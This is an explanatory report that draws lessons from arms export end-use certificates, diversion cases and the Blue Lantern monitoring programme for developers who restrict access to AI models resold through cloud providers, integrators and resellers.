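# Lessons from arms export end-use monitoring for restricting AI models resold through intermediaries

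## How weapons and AI models reach buyers through other sellers

End-use monitoring means checking who ends up using an exported weapon and what they use it for. Exporting governments do this because each buyer can pass the weapon on to someone else. In 1996, the US Congress made such monitoring a legal duty. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. They restrict who may use their models, but they also sell them through cloud providers, software firms and resellers, so they may never deal with the people who use them.

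A US manufacturer might ship a consignment of semiautomatic rifles to a distributor abroad, which supplies a local dealer, who sells one rifle to a customer. A language model can pass through more intermediaries. Its developer supplies it to a cloud provider, which runs it on its own servers. A software company, the integrator, uses the cloud service to build the model into a product, such as a tool for reviewing contracts. A regional reseller sells subscriptions to the tool, and a law firm buys one.

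| Position | Rifle | AI model |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Maker | Manufacturer: knows the distributor | Developer: knows the cloud provider |
| First tier | Foreign distributor: knows the manufacturer and the dealer | Cloud provider: knows the developer and the integrator |
| Second tier | Local dealer: knows the distributor and the user | Integrator: knows the cloud provider and the reseller, and the user too if it runs the login accounts |
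| Third tier | User: knows the dealer | Regional reseller: knows the integrator and the user |
| Fourth tier | (none) | User: knows the reseller, and perhaps the integrator |

A tier is one step in a chain of sales. The first tier buys from the maker, and the second tier buys from the first. Any party between the maker and the user is an intermediary. With both weapons and AI models, the maker knows about sales beyond the first tier only if someone further down the chain sends it records.

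### The terms of export control

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to particular parties abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distinguishes several parties on its application form. The purchaser agrees to buy the item. An intermediate consignee, often a freight forwarder, takes possession only to deliver it. The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives it, and the end user is the party that "receives and ultimately uses" it. One company may fill several of these roles, but a forwarding agent or other intermediary cannot be the end user.

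A dealer fits this scheme awkwardly, since it can be the main recipient of goods it doesn't intend to use. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, shows how common this is. The US exported about $1,032 million of nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. Roughly two thirds, $705 million, went to resellers, meaning private retailers, wholesalers and distributors. Government bodies received $159 million and private end users $96 million. The reseller figure probably somewhat overstates the value of exports whose end users are unknown, because a distributor that buys on behalf of a government may appear in the data as a reseller. GAO was still concerned about such sales, because one reseller with a government client reportedly sold a number of guns that police later recovered from crimes.

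End use is the purpose for which the end user uses the item. A glossary from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock defines it more loosely, as how the *ultimate consignee* intends to use the goods. Under that definition, a dealer could truthfully answer "resale" without telling the licensing officer anything about what happens to the rifle afterwards.

Diversion is the movement of an item to a user or use that the exporting authority or seller did not approve. Commerce officials gave GAO two examples. In one, a US firearm was licensed for export to one country, but someone moved it to a neighbouring country, where an assassin used it in a political killing. In the other, US firearms reached Russia through commercial resellers in third countries.

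Retransfer is any later transfer of an exported item to a new holder, use or country. The exporting government may consent to it, so retransfer is not necessarily diversion. Retransfer across a border is usually called reexport, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defined for arms as sending a defence article from one foreign country to another. US officials also use the term "third-party transfers". The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* describes these as the process by which partner countries get permission to pass American arms to somebody else.

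American arms export law continues to control an item through these later steps. The preamble to the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a reorganisation of the rules for military exports, lists export, reexport and retransfer as activities that need a licence or other authorisation. It also gives the department's view that a defence article remains controlled after it is built into a non-military product. A foreign manufacturer that puts a controlled American sensor into a civilian vehicle therefore cannot resell the sensor freely. The closest equivalent in the AI chain is an integrator that sells, for example, a contract-review tool with a language model inside it.

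### Who licenses what in the United States

Three US departments oversee arms exports. The State Department licenses commercial exports of items on the US Munitions List, which covers military goods and services. GAO's *Export Controls* (2023) calls these exports direct commercial sales when private companies negotiate them directly with foreign buyers. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, which have both civil and military applications. Since March 2020 it has also licensed most nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms, while State still licenses fully automatic ones. The Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, handles government-to-government transfers, known as foreign military sales.

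Each department also monitors what happens to the goods, State through its Blue Lantern programme and Defense through Golden Sentry. President Trump's executive order of February 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), directed the three departments to set up a group to coordinate their monitoring. It also described the third-party transfer process as "onerous" and called for a plan to reduce it.

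The firearms trade is a more useful comparison for AI than the sale of fighter aircraft. In a government-to-government aircraft sale, the buyer is usually also the end user and is easy to locate. Firearms mostly pass through shops and wholesalers, and BIS noted in its September 2025 firearms rule that they are typically sold through commercial channels for civil use. That rule withdrew restrictions from 2024, including a presumption against granting licences for private buyers in 36 countries where officials saw a high risk of diversion. BIS's *Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Rule* (2025) states that most pistols and rifles still need a licence for export to any country.

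The move from State to Commerce changed how many end users a licence can name. According to GAO, State allows only one, while Commerce may allow several. State also requires brokers of military goods to register. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, this requirement applies to US persons, foreign persons in the United States, and foreign persons abroad whom a US person owns or controls, but not to independent foreign brokers abroad.

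### How developers sell their models

The simplest route is a direct account. The customer signs up with the developer, accepts its terms and sends requests to servers that the developer runs or rents. There is no intermediary between them, although the customer may turn out to be an intermediary for other users.

In a cloud marketplace, another company handles the sale. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes one such arrangement between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic runs the models and processes the prompts and answers, while AWS checks the customer's credentials and sends the bill. Anthropic still deals directly with the customer, because signing up creates an Anthropic account for the customer's organisation. The customer gives the organisation's name, type, country and intended use, then accepts Anthropic's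 commercial terms and usage policy. Most of these questions resemble those that arms licensing officers ask. Marketplaces also sell finished products. For example, AWS offers Claude for Enterprise to organisations that would rather buy a working tool than build one.

A multi-model platform puts more distance between developer and customer. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS offers models from ten outside developers alongside its own. When a customer uses Claude there, AWS runs the service, sets the usage limits and processes the data, which it does not share with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Claude Platform*. The customer can also use the same AWS account to reach Claude through the Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the prompts. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says the two options differ in who operates the service and which features are available. The operator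 matters more to a developer trying to enforce restrictions, because when the cloud provider runs the service, what the developer can learn or demand depends on their contract.

Bedrock is also sold through resellers. In *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale*, Julia Chen announced for AWS that members of two partner programmes could resell it. According to CloudBlue's *AWS Partner Programs*, solution providers, in the first programme, contract directly with AWS and sell to end customers, while distributors, in the second, support other partners and handle their billing and operations. A distributor can therefore add one more company between the cloud and the user. Chen noted in a footnote that resale of Anthropic's models was "subject to certain limitations". Opti9, an American reseller, explained that partners could resell models from AI21, Cohere, Meta and Mistral at once, but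 that Anthropic put resellers through its own qualification process. In June 2026 the Swiss-based SoftwareOne (2026) announced that it too had become an authorised reseller, with customers worldwide. Anthropic can therefore name its approved Bedrock resellers even where it has never dealt with their customers, which means it knows one more tier of the supply chain than the rifle manufacturer in the example above.

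Other customers get a model inside an integrator's product. Chen gives the example of Cisco, the network equipment company, which uses Bedrock to support some of its features. Someone who uses one of these features has an agreement with Cisco and doesn't need an account with AWS or the model's developer. They may not know which model they are using.

The last route is to distribute a copy of the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A developer can license the file to one customer or publish it for anyone to download, as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have done with many of their models.

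### Hosted access and holding the weights

Every route except the last gives hosted access, meaning that the model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud provider controls, and the user never holds a copy. Whoever operates the servers can therefore refuse the user's next request. An export licence can also expire or become invalid, but that only stops further shipments, and the rifles already delivered keep working.

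Customers can still pass hosted access to others by sharing a password, handing over an API key (a string of characters that lets software send requests on an account), or setting up a server that relays other people's requests. Some of this is ordinary business. Anthropic documents short-term keys for customers who need to give a credential to a separate program, including a gateway that forwards requests to models. Each key expires within 12 hours. This limit makes a leaked key less useful, but it doesn't stop a customer from repeatedly issuing new keys or relaying requests for outsiders.

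Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer, and the developer cannot shut it off. Weights resemble exported weapons in this way, but they are harder to control because they can be copied. An inspector can discover that rifles are missing by counting those in a warehouse. The same check would not reveal that a company had passed on a copy of a model, because the company would still have its own.

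In a single chain, some parties can have a working copy of the model while others have only hosted access. AWS runs Bedrock entirely on infrastructure it controls, so AWS, as the first tier, has a working copy, and the integrators, resellers and users below it can use the model only through hosted access.

### Who may use it, where, and for what

Sellers and governments may restrict who uses an item, by naming approved users or excluding certain owners. They may also restrict where it goes or what it is used for, as when a government supplies rifles for police work only.

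Anthropic's policy on China shows how checking a customer's location differs from checking its identity. Anthropic's terms already barred use in certain regions, but companies from those regions kept getting access, including through subsidiaries in other countries. In response, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) added a rule that excludes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent would have passed the old location test but fails the new identity test. An approved European company passes the identity test, but its employee fails the location test when logging in from an unsupported region. A customer that passes both tests can still use the model for a forbidden purpose.

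Enforcing these restrictions also requires different information, held at different tiers of the supply chain. Ownership can be checked against company records, which the seller that signs up the customer is best placed to request. Location can change after the sale. Purpose is harder still to check, because before the sale the seller has only the buyer's statement of intent. Evidence that a rifle has been misused tends to emerge after the harm. With hosted access to a model, the customer's prompts may show the purpose, but only to a company that can read them, and the developer cannot read them on Bedrock.

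The U.S. Code requires the government to monitor exported arms, expressly including those transferred to a third country or another third party. As far as practicable, the monitoring programme must give "reasonable assurance" that recipients comply with US requirements on use, transfers and security, and that the arms are used for the purposes for which the government provided them.

A developer's terms of service bind fewer parties, because a contract ordinarily binds only those who agree to it. The cloud provider has agreed to the developer's conditions, but the law firm at the end of the chain has agreed to the reseller's or integrator's terms, which may not repeat them. Even if the law firm's contract includes a condition, it has little force if no company in the chain can detect a breach and cut off access. Which controls still bind the last buyer when the maker deals only with the first?

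## End-use certificates: what the buyer promises

Before licensing an arms sale, an exporting government usually asks for an end-use certificate from the buyer. This signed statement names the end user and the end use, and usually includes a promise not to pass the goods on without consent. The exporter submits the certificate with its licence application. If the buyer is a government body, its government issues the certificate. A private company signs its own version, often called an end-use statement.

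### What goes into a certificate

Suppose a police force orders 500 rifles from a foreign manufacturer. Its certificate first gives the names and addresses of the manufacturer and the police force, and the country where the rifles will stay. It then describes the rifles and gives their quantity or value. A contract or order number links the certificate to this one purchase. These entries make the certificate harder to reuse. *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths 2010), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines several defective documents. One certificate, supposedly from Equatorial Guinea's Ministry of Security, named no exporter, so several brokers could have presented it in several countries.

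The police force next states the end use, here ordinary police work, and promises not to use the rifles for anything else. It then makes a promise about retransfer. According to the Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?* (2008), the usual versions range from an outright ban on re-export to a duty only to notify the exporting government. In between, the buyer may need that government's consent, may resell freely to listed countries, or may need permission only from its own authorities.

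In some certificates, the buyer also agrees to let officials from the exporting government inspect the rifles on site after delivery. Bromley and Griffiths compared the certificate guidelines of the European Union, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Only the Wassenaar guidelines included on-site checks, and only as an option. All three also treated the ban on re-export and the details of any intermediaries as optional, although these entries matter most when goods pass through several sellers.

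Finally, a representative of the police force signs and dates the certificate, giving a name and position, and an official stamps it. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and two partner organisations, distinguishes between certification, authentication and verification. Certification is the importing government's stamp and signature. Authentication means checking that nobody has forged or altered the certificate, for example by asking the ministry whether the signature is real. Verification means checking that the contents are true and the stated end use is credible, since an authentic certificate can still name a police force that has no use for 500 rifles.

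### Import and delivery certificates

Licensing officers also handle several other documents, which establish less than an end-use certificate does.

| Document | Who issues it | What it establishes |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| End-use certificate | The end user or its government, before export | Who will use the goods, for what, and what they promise about retransfer |
| Import certificate | The importing government or another trusted third party, before export | The named importer intends to bring in these goods |
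| Import licence | The importing government, before import | The importer has permission to bring them in |
| Delivery verification certificate | The importing country's authorities, usually customs, after arrival | The shipment reached the approved recipient |

A government that issues an international import certificate confirms that it knows of the purchase and doesn't object. It makes no promise about what happens to the goods later. In 2011, however, commenters told the U.S. Department of State that many foreign governments also treated the American import certificate as an end-use assurance.

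Bromley and Griffiths describe two cases in which officials relied on import papers and some of the rifles went to Iraq instead. In 2005, British import licences helped secure permission to move more than 100,000 AK-47-type rifles from Bosnia to the United Kingdom. At least 78,000 arrived, but at least one shipment went to Iraqi government forces. A Swiss import certificate from the same year covered 30,000 such rifles. Only 4,272 reached Switzerland, while 11,960 went to Iraqi forces using Swiss certificates. The broker cancelled the Swiss import licence after the last shipment left for Iraq, and later said that somebody else had used the papers without his knowledge.

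A delivery verification certificate would have revealed that the rifles were missing, but only after they had gone. It also doesn't stop a buyer from taking delivery and then reselling.

### Form DSP-83 and consent to retransfer

The American end-use certificate is form DSP-83, the nontransfer and use certificate. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission*, published in December 2025, exporters must supply one for classified items and for "significant military equipment", a category of goods with substantial military utility. The exporter, the foreign consignee and the foreign end user all sign. The department expects about 2,947 forms a year. It still requires ink signatures, so applicants print the form, collect the signatures and upload the signed copy.

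The end user promises not to re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the goods outside the named country, or to any other person, without the department's prior written approval. This is stricter than a ban on re-export because "any other person" includes buyers inside the country. A police force that sold its rifles to a security company in the same city would break the promise. If the end user is private, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-transfer and use assurances* also allows the department to require the destination country's government to sign.

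The duty to seek American consent applies even without the DSP-83. The Small Arms Survey explains that US rules require exporters of military goods to put a clause in the sales contract that forbids retransfer, or a change of end use, without prior written approval. In government-to-government sales, the buyer accepts a similar condition in the letter that authorises the deal. The State Department says it uses the DSP-83 to get assurances that the foreign parties know about the restriction and agree to it. Those assurances are evidence that makes it hard for those parties to plead ignorance later.

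The distributor and dealer in the earlier example would not normally sign this State Department form, because their semiautomatic rifles fall under Commerce.

### Why a certificate might prevent diversion

A certificate is only paper, so any claim that it prevents diversion rests on assumptions about the people who produce and read it. There are four:

1. The certificate is authentic.
2. The person who signed it had the authority to do so.
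3. That person was honest about who would receive the goods, and the end user means to keep the promise.
4. If the end user breaks the promise, someone will notice and act.

If the first three hold, the goods go to the approved user. The fourth gives that user a reason not to change its mind afterwards. Investigators have documented failures of all four.

Even clumsy forgeries can succeed. A Polish licensing officer approved weapons for Yemen on a certificate from the "People's Democratic Republic of Yemen", a state that had ceased to exist two years earlier. The weapons went to Croatia. In 2006, UN investigators obtained a more careful forgery, a certificate for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets that appeared to bear the signature of Burkina Faso's security minister. According to Domit and colleagues, it had the same date and reference number as a genuine certificate, and Burkina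 Faso's government later confirmed that it was false. Sweden tries to make forgery harder by printing its own certificates on banknote paper. The signed copy returns through the Swedish embassy in the buyer's country, so the broker isn't the only person to handle it.

The person who signs a certificate may also lack the authority to act for the end user. A UN panel on Libya, quoted in Armament Research Services' *Arms diversion in Libya*, described a contract for 5,000 pistols between a broker and a representative of the Libyan interior ministry, followed by a certificate for 15,000. The Libyan embassy in the United Arab Emirates eventually asked the supplier to stop the deal because the ministry knew nothing about it, but 1,500 pistols had already been delivered.

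Dishonest officials sell certificates, and the Small Arms Survey describes two kinds of sale. In the cheaper kind, the official signs and stamps a form, often leaving the supplier and goods blank, but won't vouch for it if a foreign licensing officer calls. One observer knew of prices from $200 for a Rwandan document to $2,000 for one from Chad. In the more expensive and much rarer kind, the official also promises to assure any caller that the deal is legitimate, sometimes for a percentage of the deal's value. Calling the right ministry will therefore catch forgeries and the cheaper certificates, but not the more expensive ones.

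A dishonest signatory can defeat checks on an end-use certificate. In July 2000, Ukraine approved the export of 113 tons of ammunition to Côte d'Ivoire on a certificate signed by the head of state, General Robert Gueï. Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001) reports that Ukraine said it had taken steps to authenticate the certificate and had sent a representative with the flight. The certificate was authentic and nobody in the country had more authority to sign it, but most of the cargo was moved to another aircraft and flown to Liberia in a scheme to which Gueï was a party. In 1999, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Sustaining the Conflict* (2007), Burkina Faso had also sent weapons on to Liberia despite the certificate it had signed.

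End users don't always plan a breach from the start. In 2003, Switzerland exported more than 225,000 grenades to a Middle Eastern government that had signed a declaration against re-export. The next year, that government donated some of them to another state, which lost them. Swiss officials regarded this as diversion, but their form did not define "re-export" or distinguish it from a gift or a loan. They rewrote the form in 2012.

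A breach can also take years to come to light. Swiss media reported the grenades in Syria in 2012, eight years after the donation. Other breaches are found sooner. In December 2015 a Bulgarian anti-tank missile tube was exported to the United States on a certificate naming the United States as end user. Within ten weeks, Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, documented it in Ramadi, Iraq. In both cases outsiders noticed the weapon because it was in a war that journalists and investigators were watching. A rifle that ends up with a private security firm in a peaceful country is much less likely to be noticed.

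### The guns that went to Liberia

Liberia had been under a UN arms embargo since 1992, so anyone supplying it with weapons needed paperwork in another country's name. Pecos, a company registered in Guinea, provided it. A UN panel of experts learned that a Slovak arms dealer had set up Pecos in 1997 and that the company presented itself as a buyer for Guinea's defence ministry, according to Human Rights Watch. The panel found that Pecos supplied forged certificates in the Guinean government's name, which arms dealers used in several countries. Sanjivan Ruprah, an arms dealer with close ties to the Liberian government, said that such certificates were available within 24 hours for $50,000, according to The Slovak Spectator (2001).

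One of the deals involved Slovak sub-machine guns that Uganda's army had bought through an Egyptian broker. The army found that the guns didn't meet the contract and asked him to return them to the manufacturer. Instead, he sold them to Pecos, and the paperwork gave Guinea as the destination. The Small Arms Survey's *Deadly Deception* bases its description of the deal on the panel's account, which drew on contracts, flight plans and cargo papers.

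The transport had a cover story too. In early November 2000, an Ilyushin-18 airliner left Moldova for the United Arab Emirates, supposedly to collect stranded passengers. The company that had chartered it out said the passengers had already flown home by the time it arrived. The crew then received an offer to carry "technical equipment" from Uganda to Liberia. The aircraft picked up seven tons of sealed boxes containing 1,000 guns at Entebbe and landed in Monrovia, the Liberian capital, on 22 November.

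Three days later the crew returned to Uganda for the other 1,250. By then the Ugandan government had learned of the broker's sale to Pecos. It investigated, found that the flight plan indicated Liberia although the declared destination was Guinea, and impounded the aircraft.

The UN panel blamed the governments that had accepted Pecos's certificates. It wrote that Pecos might not have lasted if any exporting country had tried to verify that Guinea was the real end user. That is persuasive for sales where a licensing officer had a Guinean certificate and could have called the ministry in Conakry. It is less persuasive for the guns Slovakia had sold to Uganda, which really was the intended end user. The Small Arms Survey concludes that neither on-site inspections nor a duty to report retransfers would have prevented this diversion, because Uganda believed it was returning faulty goods. The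 Ugandan government was better placed to check, but it had left the return to its broker. A certificate that bound Uganda could not control an intermediary to whom Uganda had handed the guns in good faith.

The United Nations' *Expert Panel on Liberia Presents Report to Security Council* (2001) records that the panel asked for a standard certificate giving the name, address and telephone number of the signing authority, along with the details and licence of any broker. UN experts repeated the request the next year, according to UN News (2002). By then traffickers had switched to Nigerian certificates. For one 200-ton consignment, brokers prepared two sets of documents. The set for Yugoslav officials showed weapons going to Nigeria, while the set for the transport agent correctly showed Liberia as the destination but described the cargo as mine drilling equipment. Comparing the two sets would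 have revealed the deception, but a standard form would not have. In 2025 Domit and colleagues were still proposing a voluntary international template.

### How often governments check

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2001 that authorities "almost never" checked the documents behind such deals. It was describing the Liberian cases and arms controls in central and eastern Europe, and was campaigning for reform. Three later studies looked more widely, but none measured how often authorities checked the documents.

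The Small Arms Survey's 2008 study used laws, national reports and interviews with officials to compare ten leading exporters of small arms, including the United States, Germany, China and Brazil. Nearly all ten had suitable rules on paper, and several assigned their embassies to check certificates. But with rare exceptions, the governments provided no information about what their officials did in practice, so the study could not establish how often they verified a certificate before approving a sale. The same publication opens with the claim that failure to check a certificate's authenticity is "often the case", which its collection of trafficking cases supports better than the ten-country comparison does. Of the ten countries, only the United Kingdom and the United States reported monitoring small arms after delivery, and neither did so consistently.

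Bromley and Griffiths, writing for SIPRI in 2010, reviewed international guidelines, reproduced five sets of documents, and concluded that proper scrutiny was often lacking. They chose the five sets to illustrate problems, so we can't infer from them how often certificates fail. They also found that the guidelines focused on certificates from governments and said little about those signed by private companies, even though brokers and other private firms were becoming more involved in the trade.

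The UNIDIR study draws on the largest set of documents, 75 from 15 countries over 20 years, which Conflict Armament Research analysed in 2019. Only 35 clearly named the exporter, and only 14 gave the exporter's full address. Nearly half of the certificates lacked a unique reference number. Almost all the documents contained a promise not to re-export, but in 19 different wordings.

All 75 certificates were linked to weapons that were later diverted. Without a comparable set from deliveries that were not diverted, nobody can tell whether a missing address makes diversion more likely or is simply common. The sample also cannot show that promises against re-export are useless, because any buyers who kept theirs would not appear in it. It does show that exporting governments issued licences based on incomplete forms, many of which a careful officer would have questioned.

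Domit and colleagues also read the 70 public reports that members of the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on conventional weapons, had filed on how they carry it out. At least 61 states reported using end-use documents, and 50 said they examined the parties to a proposed transfer. The governments were describing their own systems, and another 23 states had kept their reports confidential. A state could truthfully give the same answers even if it checked only one certificate in a hundred.

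### Liability and records

Defenders of certificates can accept most of this and still want one for every sale, because a certificate creates liability and leaves a record even if it doesn't prevent diversion.

End-use certificates are valuable as records. When Conflict Armament Research found the missile tube in Ramadi, Bulgarian officials could show that they had licensed it only for the United States. After a helicopter from Belarus appeared at a Libyan airbase, Belarus could tell UN investigators that the buyer, the United Arab Emirates, had never asked for permission to pass it on. Old certificates also help expose new frauds. Investigators could see that the false Burkina Faso certificate had the same number as a real one only because someone had kept the original. After the Liberian cases, the UN panel asked every state that had supplied arms on a certificate mentioning Pecos to investigate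 where the arms went, and governments could find those sales because the company's name was in their files.

End-use certificates create only weak liability. The Small Arms Survey describes most promises about end use as little more than a "declaration of honour". Unless the sales contract repeats them, the exporting government often has no legal remedy if the buyer breaks them. Its main sanction is to refuse future licences, which is official policy in Belgium and Germany. That should deter an army that needs spare parts and ammunition for decades, but it does little to deter a front company, whose owners can register another one. The certificate is therefore most useful against buyers who have a reputation to protect or need continuing supplies, and these buyers are also the easiest to trace without it.

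### When the signer is a distributor

In the cases so far, the person signing has at least claimed to know who would use the weapons. A distributor that buys rifles for stock doesn't know who will use them, because its customers may not have decided to buy yet.

The Wassenaar guidelines treat a firm that resells goods on the local market as the end user. A distributor can therefore complete the form as the end user, even though it won't use the goods itself. Officials can check that the distributor exists, holds a licence and has a clean record, but these checks give them no information about its customers. Canada, for example, accepted end-use statements from businesses buying sporting firearms and had its embassies confirm that the businesses were reputable.

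The distributor can honestly promise what it will do itself, but not what a customer will do with a rifle. It can undertake to sell only within its own country or in countries named on the licence, as some export agreements require. A British form asked the buyer to list the countries to which it was likely to transfer the arms. The distributor could also agree to sell only to licensed customers, to record each sale and to show the records on request. A reseller of an AI tool is in the same position when it signs a promise about next year's subscribers. It can promise to refuse companies that fail an ownership test, but it can't say which companies will apply or how they will use the model.

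American rules for manufacturing under licence instead require the agreement to limit a foreign manufacturer's sales to an approved territory (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). If the product is significant military equipment, the foreign end user must also complete a DSP-83 before any transfer. The manufacturer accepts the territorial limit at the start, and each end user signs once it is known. The certificate therefore names a real end user again, but every customer requires a new form and a new check. A factory that supplies a few armies can manage that, but a distributor that supplies hundreds of shops would have to trust each shop to collect a certificate from everyone who bought a rifle.

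## Blue Lantern and other checks on the buyer and the goods

An end-use certificate records what a buyer has promised. Someone has to ask questions or inspect in person to learn whether the buyer exists, ordered the goods and is keeping its promise. US embassy staff do this for commercial arms exports under Blue Lantern, which Jensen, writing for exporters, dates to 1990. Golden Sentry covers government-to-government transfers.

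### A Blue Lantern case from start to finish

Suppose an American manufacturer applies for a licence to sell 200 machine guns to a foreign interior ministry. A trading company that nobody at the State Department has heard of will take delivery at the port and pass the guns on to the ministry.

The department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which issues the licences, might select this application for any of three reasons listed in GAO's 2023 audit. An analyst may see a warning sign in the end user, the goods, the country or the shipping arrangements. A licensing officer, another State Department office or another department may refer the case. Or a name on the application may match the directorate's watch list, an internal database of banned parties and others that only need a closer look. Here the unknown trading company would be the warning sign. Jensen mentions others, such as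 an unusual route or a destination with a history of weak export controls.

The watch list had about 295,000 entries in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, which summarises the department's annual reports on Blue Lantern. Staff reviewed 173,514 name matches that year, and the directorate began checks on just over 390 licences or applications. Even if every check had started with a match, fewer than one match in 400 would have led to a check.

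Once the directorate selects the machine-gun application, it cables its questions to the US embassy in the buyer's country. An embassy officer writes to the interior ministry, the trading company or both. The directorate also recommends a visit, particularly when a company is new to the directorate. A visitor can see how the company stores weapons and tracks its stock, which a letter or phone call may not reveal.

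The officer reports by cable, and the directorate decides how to close the case. If the ministry confirms the order and the trading company has a guarded warehouse and a licence to handle weapons, the finding will probably be favourable. If the company's address is an empty flat, the finding will be unfavourable. The directorate can also close a case as "no action" when the embassy could not finish the check for reasons that don't reflect on the buyer, such as logistics. The National Law Review notes that the directorate can reopen such a case later.

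After an unfavourable finding on an application, the directorate can deny the licence, return the application without action or add conditions. It can suspend or revoke a licence it has already issued. It also updates the watch list, which makes the trading company's next application more likely to attract attention. In serious cases it may take civil action or pass the file to law enforcement.

### Checks before the licence, before shipment and after delivery

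Blue Lantern officers check different things at different stages of a sale. A pre-licence check establishes whether the parties are real, whether the end user ordered the goods and whether the details match the application. Pre-shipment checks are rare. They take place after the directorate has approved the licence but before the goods leave, when new information raises a concern. A post-shipment verification establishes whether the parties on the licence received the goods and are using them as the licence allows.

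The exporting government has the most power over the buyer at the pre-licence check, because it can still refuse the sale. But the check can only test the buyer's plans. An interior ministry that honestly intends to keep the machine guns would pass, and could still sell them two years later. A post-shipment verification can reveal that the guns are missing, but by then the government can no longer refuse the sale, which was its best means of keeping them out of the wrong hands.

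Both kinds of check depend on embassy staff who have other work. The directorate asks for pre-licence results within 30 days and post-shipment results within 45. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of State Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Export Licensing* (2019) examined six pre-licence checks, all of which ended favourably. Embassies finished three on time and a fourth in 33 days. The other two, both in the same country, took 151 and 206 days because the host government was slow to respond.

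The auditors also visited two countries and found worse delays. In one, a departing officer had not handed over the Blue Lantern work, and one check was more than 300 days overdue and another more than 600. The embassy still couldn't complete the older one because the officer who knew the right people in the host government had left. In the other country, seven checks were between 77 and 343 days late. The responsible officers in both countries had received the job after they arrived, without any training.

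According to GAO, officials from the inspector general's office said the directorate had carried out all of the audit's recommendations by March 2022. These included training for new officers and a database showing when each officer would leave, but they would not have made host governments answer faster.

### What the annual figures show

In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, the directorate began about 390 checks in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases and found 27 percent of them unfavourable. The earlier figures below come from four more summaries by the same firm: *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems* for 2018 and 2019, *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems* for 2020 and 2021, *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* for 2022, and *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* for 2024.

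| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Cases closed | Unfavourable |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 2018 | 466 | 585 | 29% |
| 2019 | 187 | 181 | 56% |
| 2020 | 272 | 181 | 24% |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 30% |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 36% |
| 2025 | over 390 | over 350 | 27% |

The jump between 2018 and 2019 is partly due to a change in counting method. Until 2018 the directorate counted every application that a check could indirectly affect, but since 2019 it has counted only those with a direct bearing on the check. Under the old method, one satisfactory visit to a company with ten pending applications could presumably have added several favourable results. The department said it made the change to avoid false assurance from irrelevant cases.

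Regional rates are even less steady. In South and Central Asia, the share of unfavourable results rose from 17 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025, but the directorate began only about six checks there in the first year and about 16 in the second, so few that one or two cases can move the rate that far.

### An unfavourable finding is not a proven diversion

The causes of the unfavourable findings show why the last column of the table does not give the share of arms exports that are diverted.

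| Cause of unfavourable finding | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Refusal to cooperate | 29 | 32 | 55 |
| Derogatory information, or party judged unreliable | 47 | 27 | 29 |
| Could not confirm order or receipt of goods | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| Could not confirm that the party exists | not listed | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Unlicensed party | 11 | 22 | not listed |
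| Unauthorised re-export or retransfer | 4 | 4 | not listed |
| Total of listed causes | 106 | 107 | 118 |
| Unfavourable cases | 77 | 123 | about 95 |

Only the unauthorised transfers are direct evidence that goods went where they should not have. A weak warehouse lock raises the risk of theft, but the rifles may all still be inside. An "unlicensed party" is a company that took part in the deal but wasn't named on the licence. It could be a hidden intermediary, but it could also be a freight company that the exporter forgot to list, and Jensen reports that several such cases in fiscal 2011 looked like administrative oversights.

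Refusal to cooperate, the most common cause of unfavourable findings in 2025, is the hardest to interpret. A company that has resold its weapons has a motive to keep an embassy officer out. But the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report* also lists a foreign party's failure to respond as grounds for an unfavourable finding, so some of the 55 cases may involve only a failure to reply.

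The causes listed for 2025 add up to about 23 more than the number of unfavourable cases, most likely because one case can have several causes, as when a company with a criminal record also turns away the inspector. The law firm's summaries do not explain the difference. In 2024 the listed causes came to 16 fewer than the cases, so that year's list must have left some causes out. The 55 refusals listed for the 95 unfavourable cases in 2025 therefore do not show that 58 percent of that year's findings rested on a refusal alone.

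Across fiscal 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024, the directorate closed 1,004 cases and found 368 unfavourable. It recorded 16 unauthorised re-exports or retransfers, equal to 1.6 percent of the closed cases. For the first three of those years, the department reported no documented instance of potential or actual diversion, so it evidently does not count every unauthorised retransfer as a diversion.

The true number of diversions among the checked cases may be higher than 16, because some of the companies that refused to cooperate may have been hiding diversions. Many of the 1,004 cases were probably pre-licence checks, when there was nothing yet to divert.

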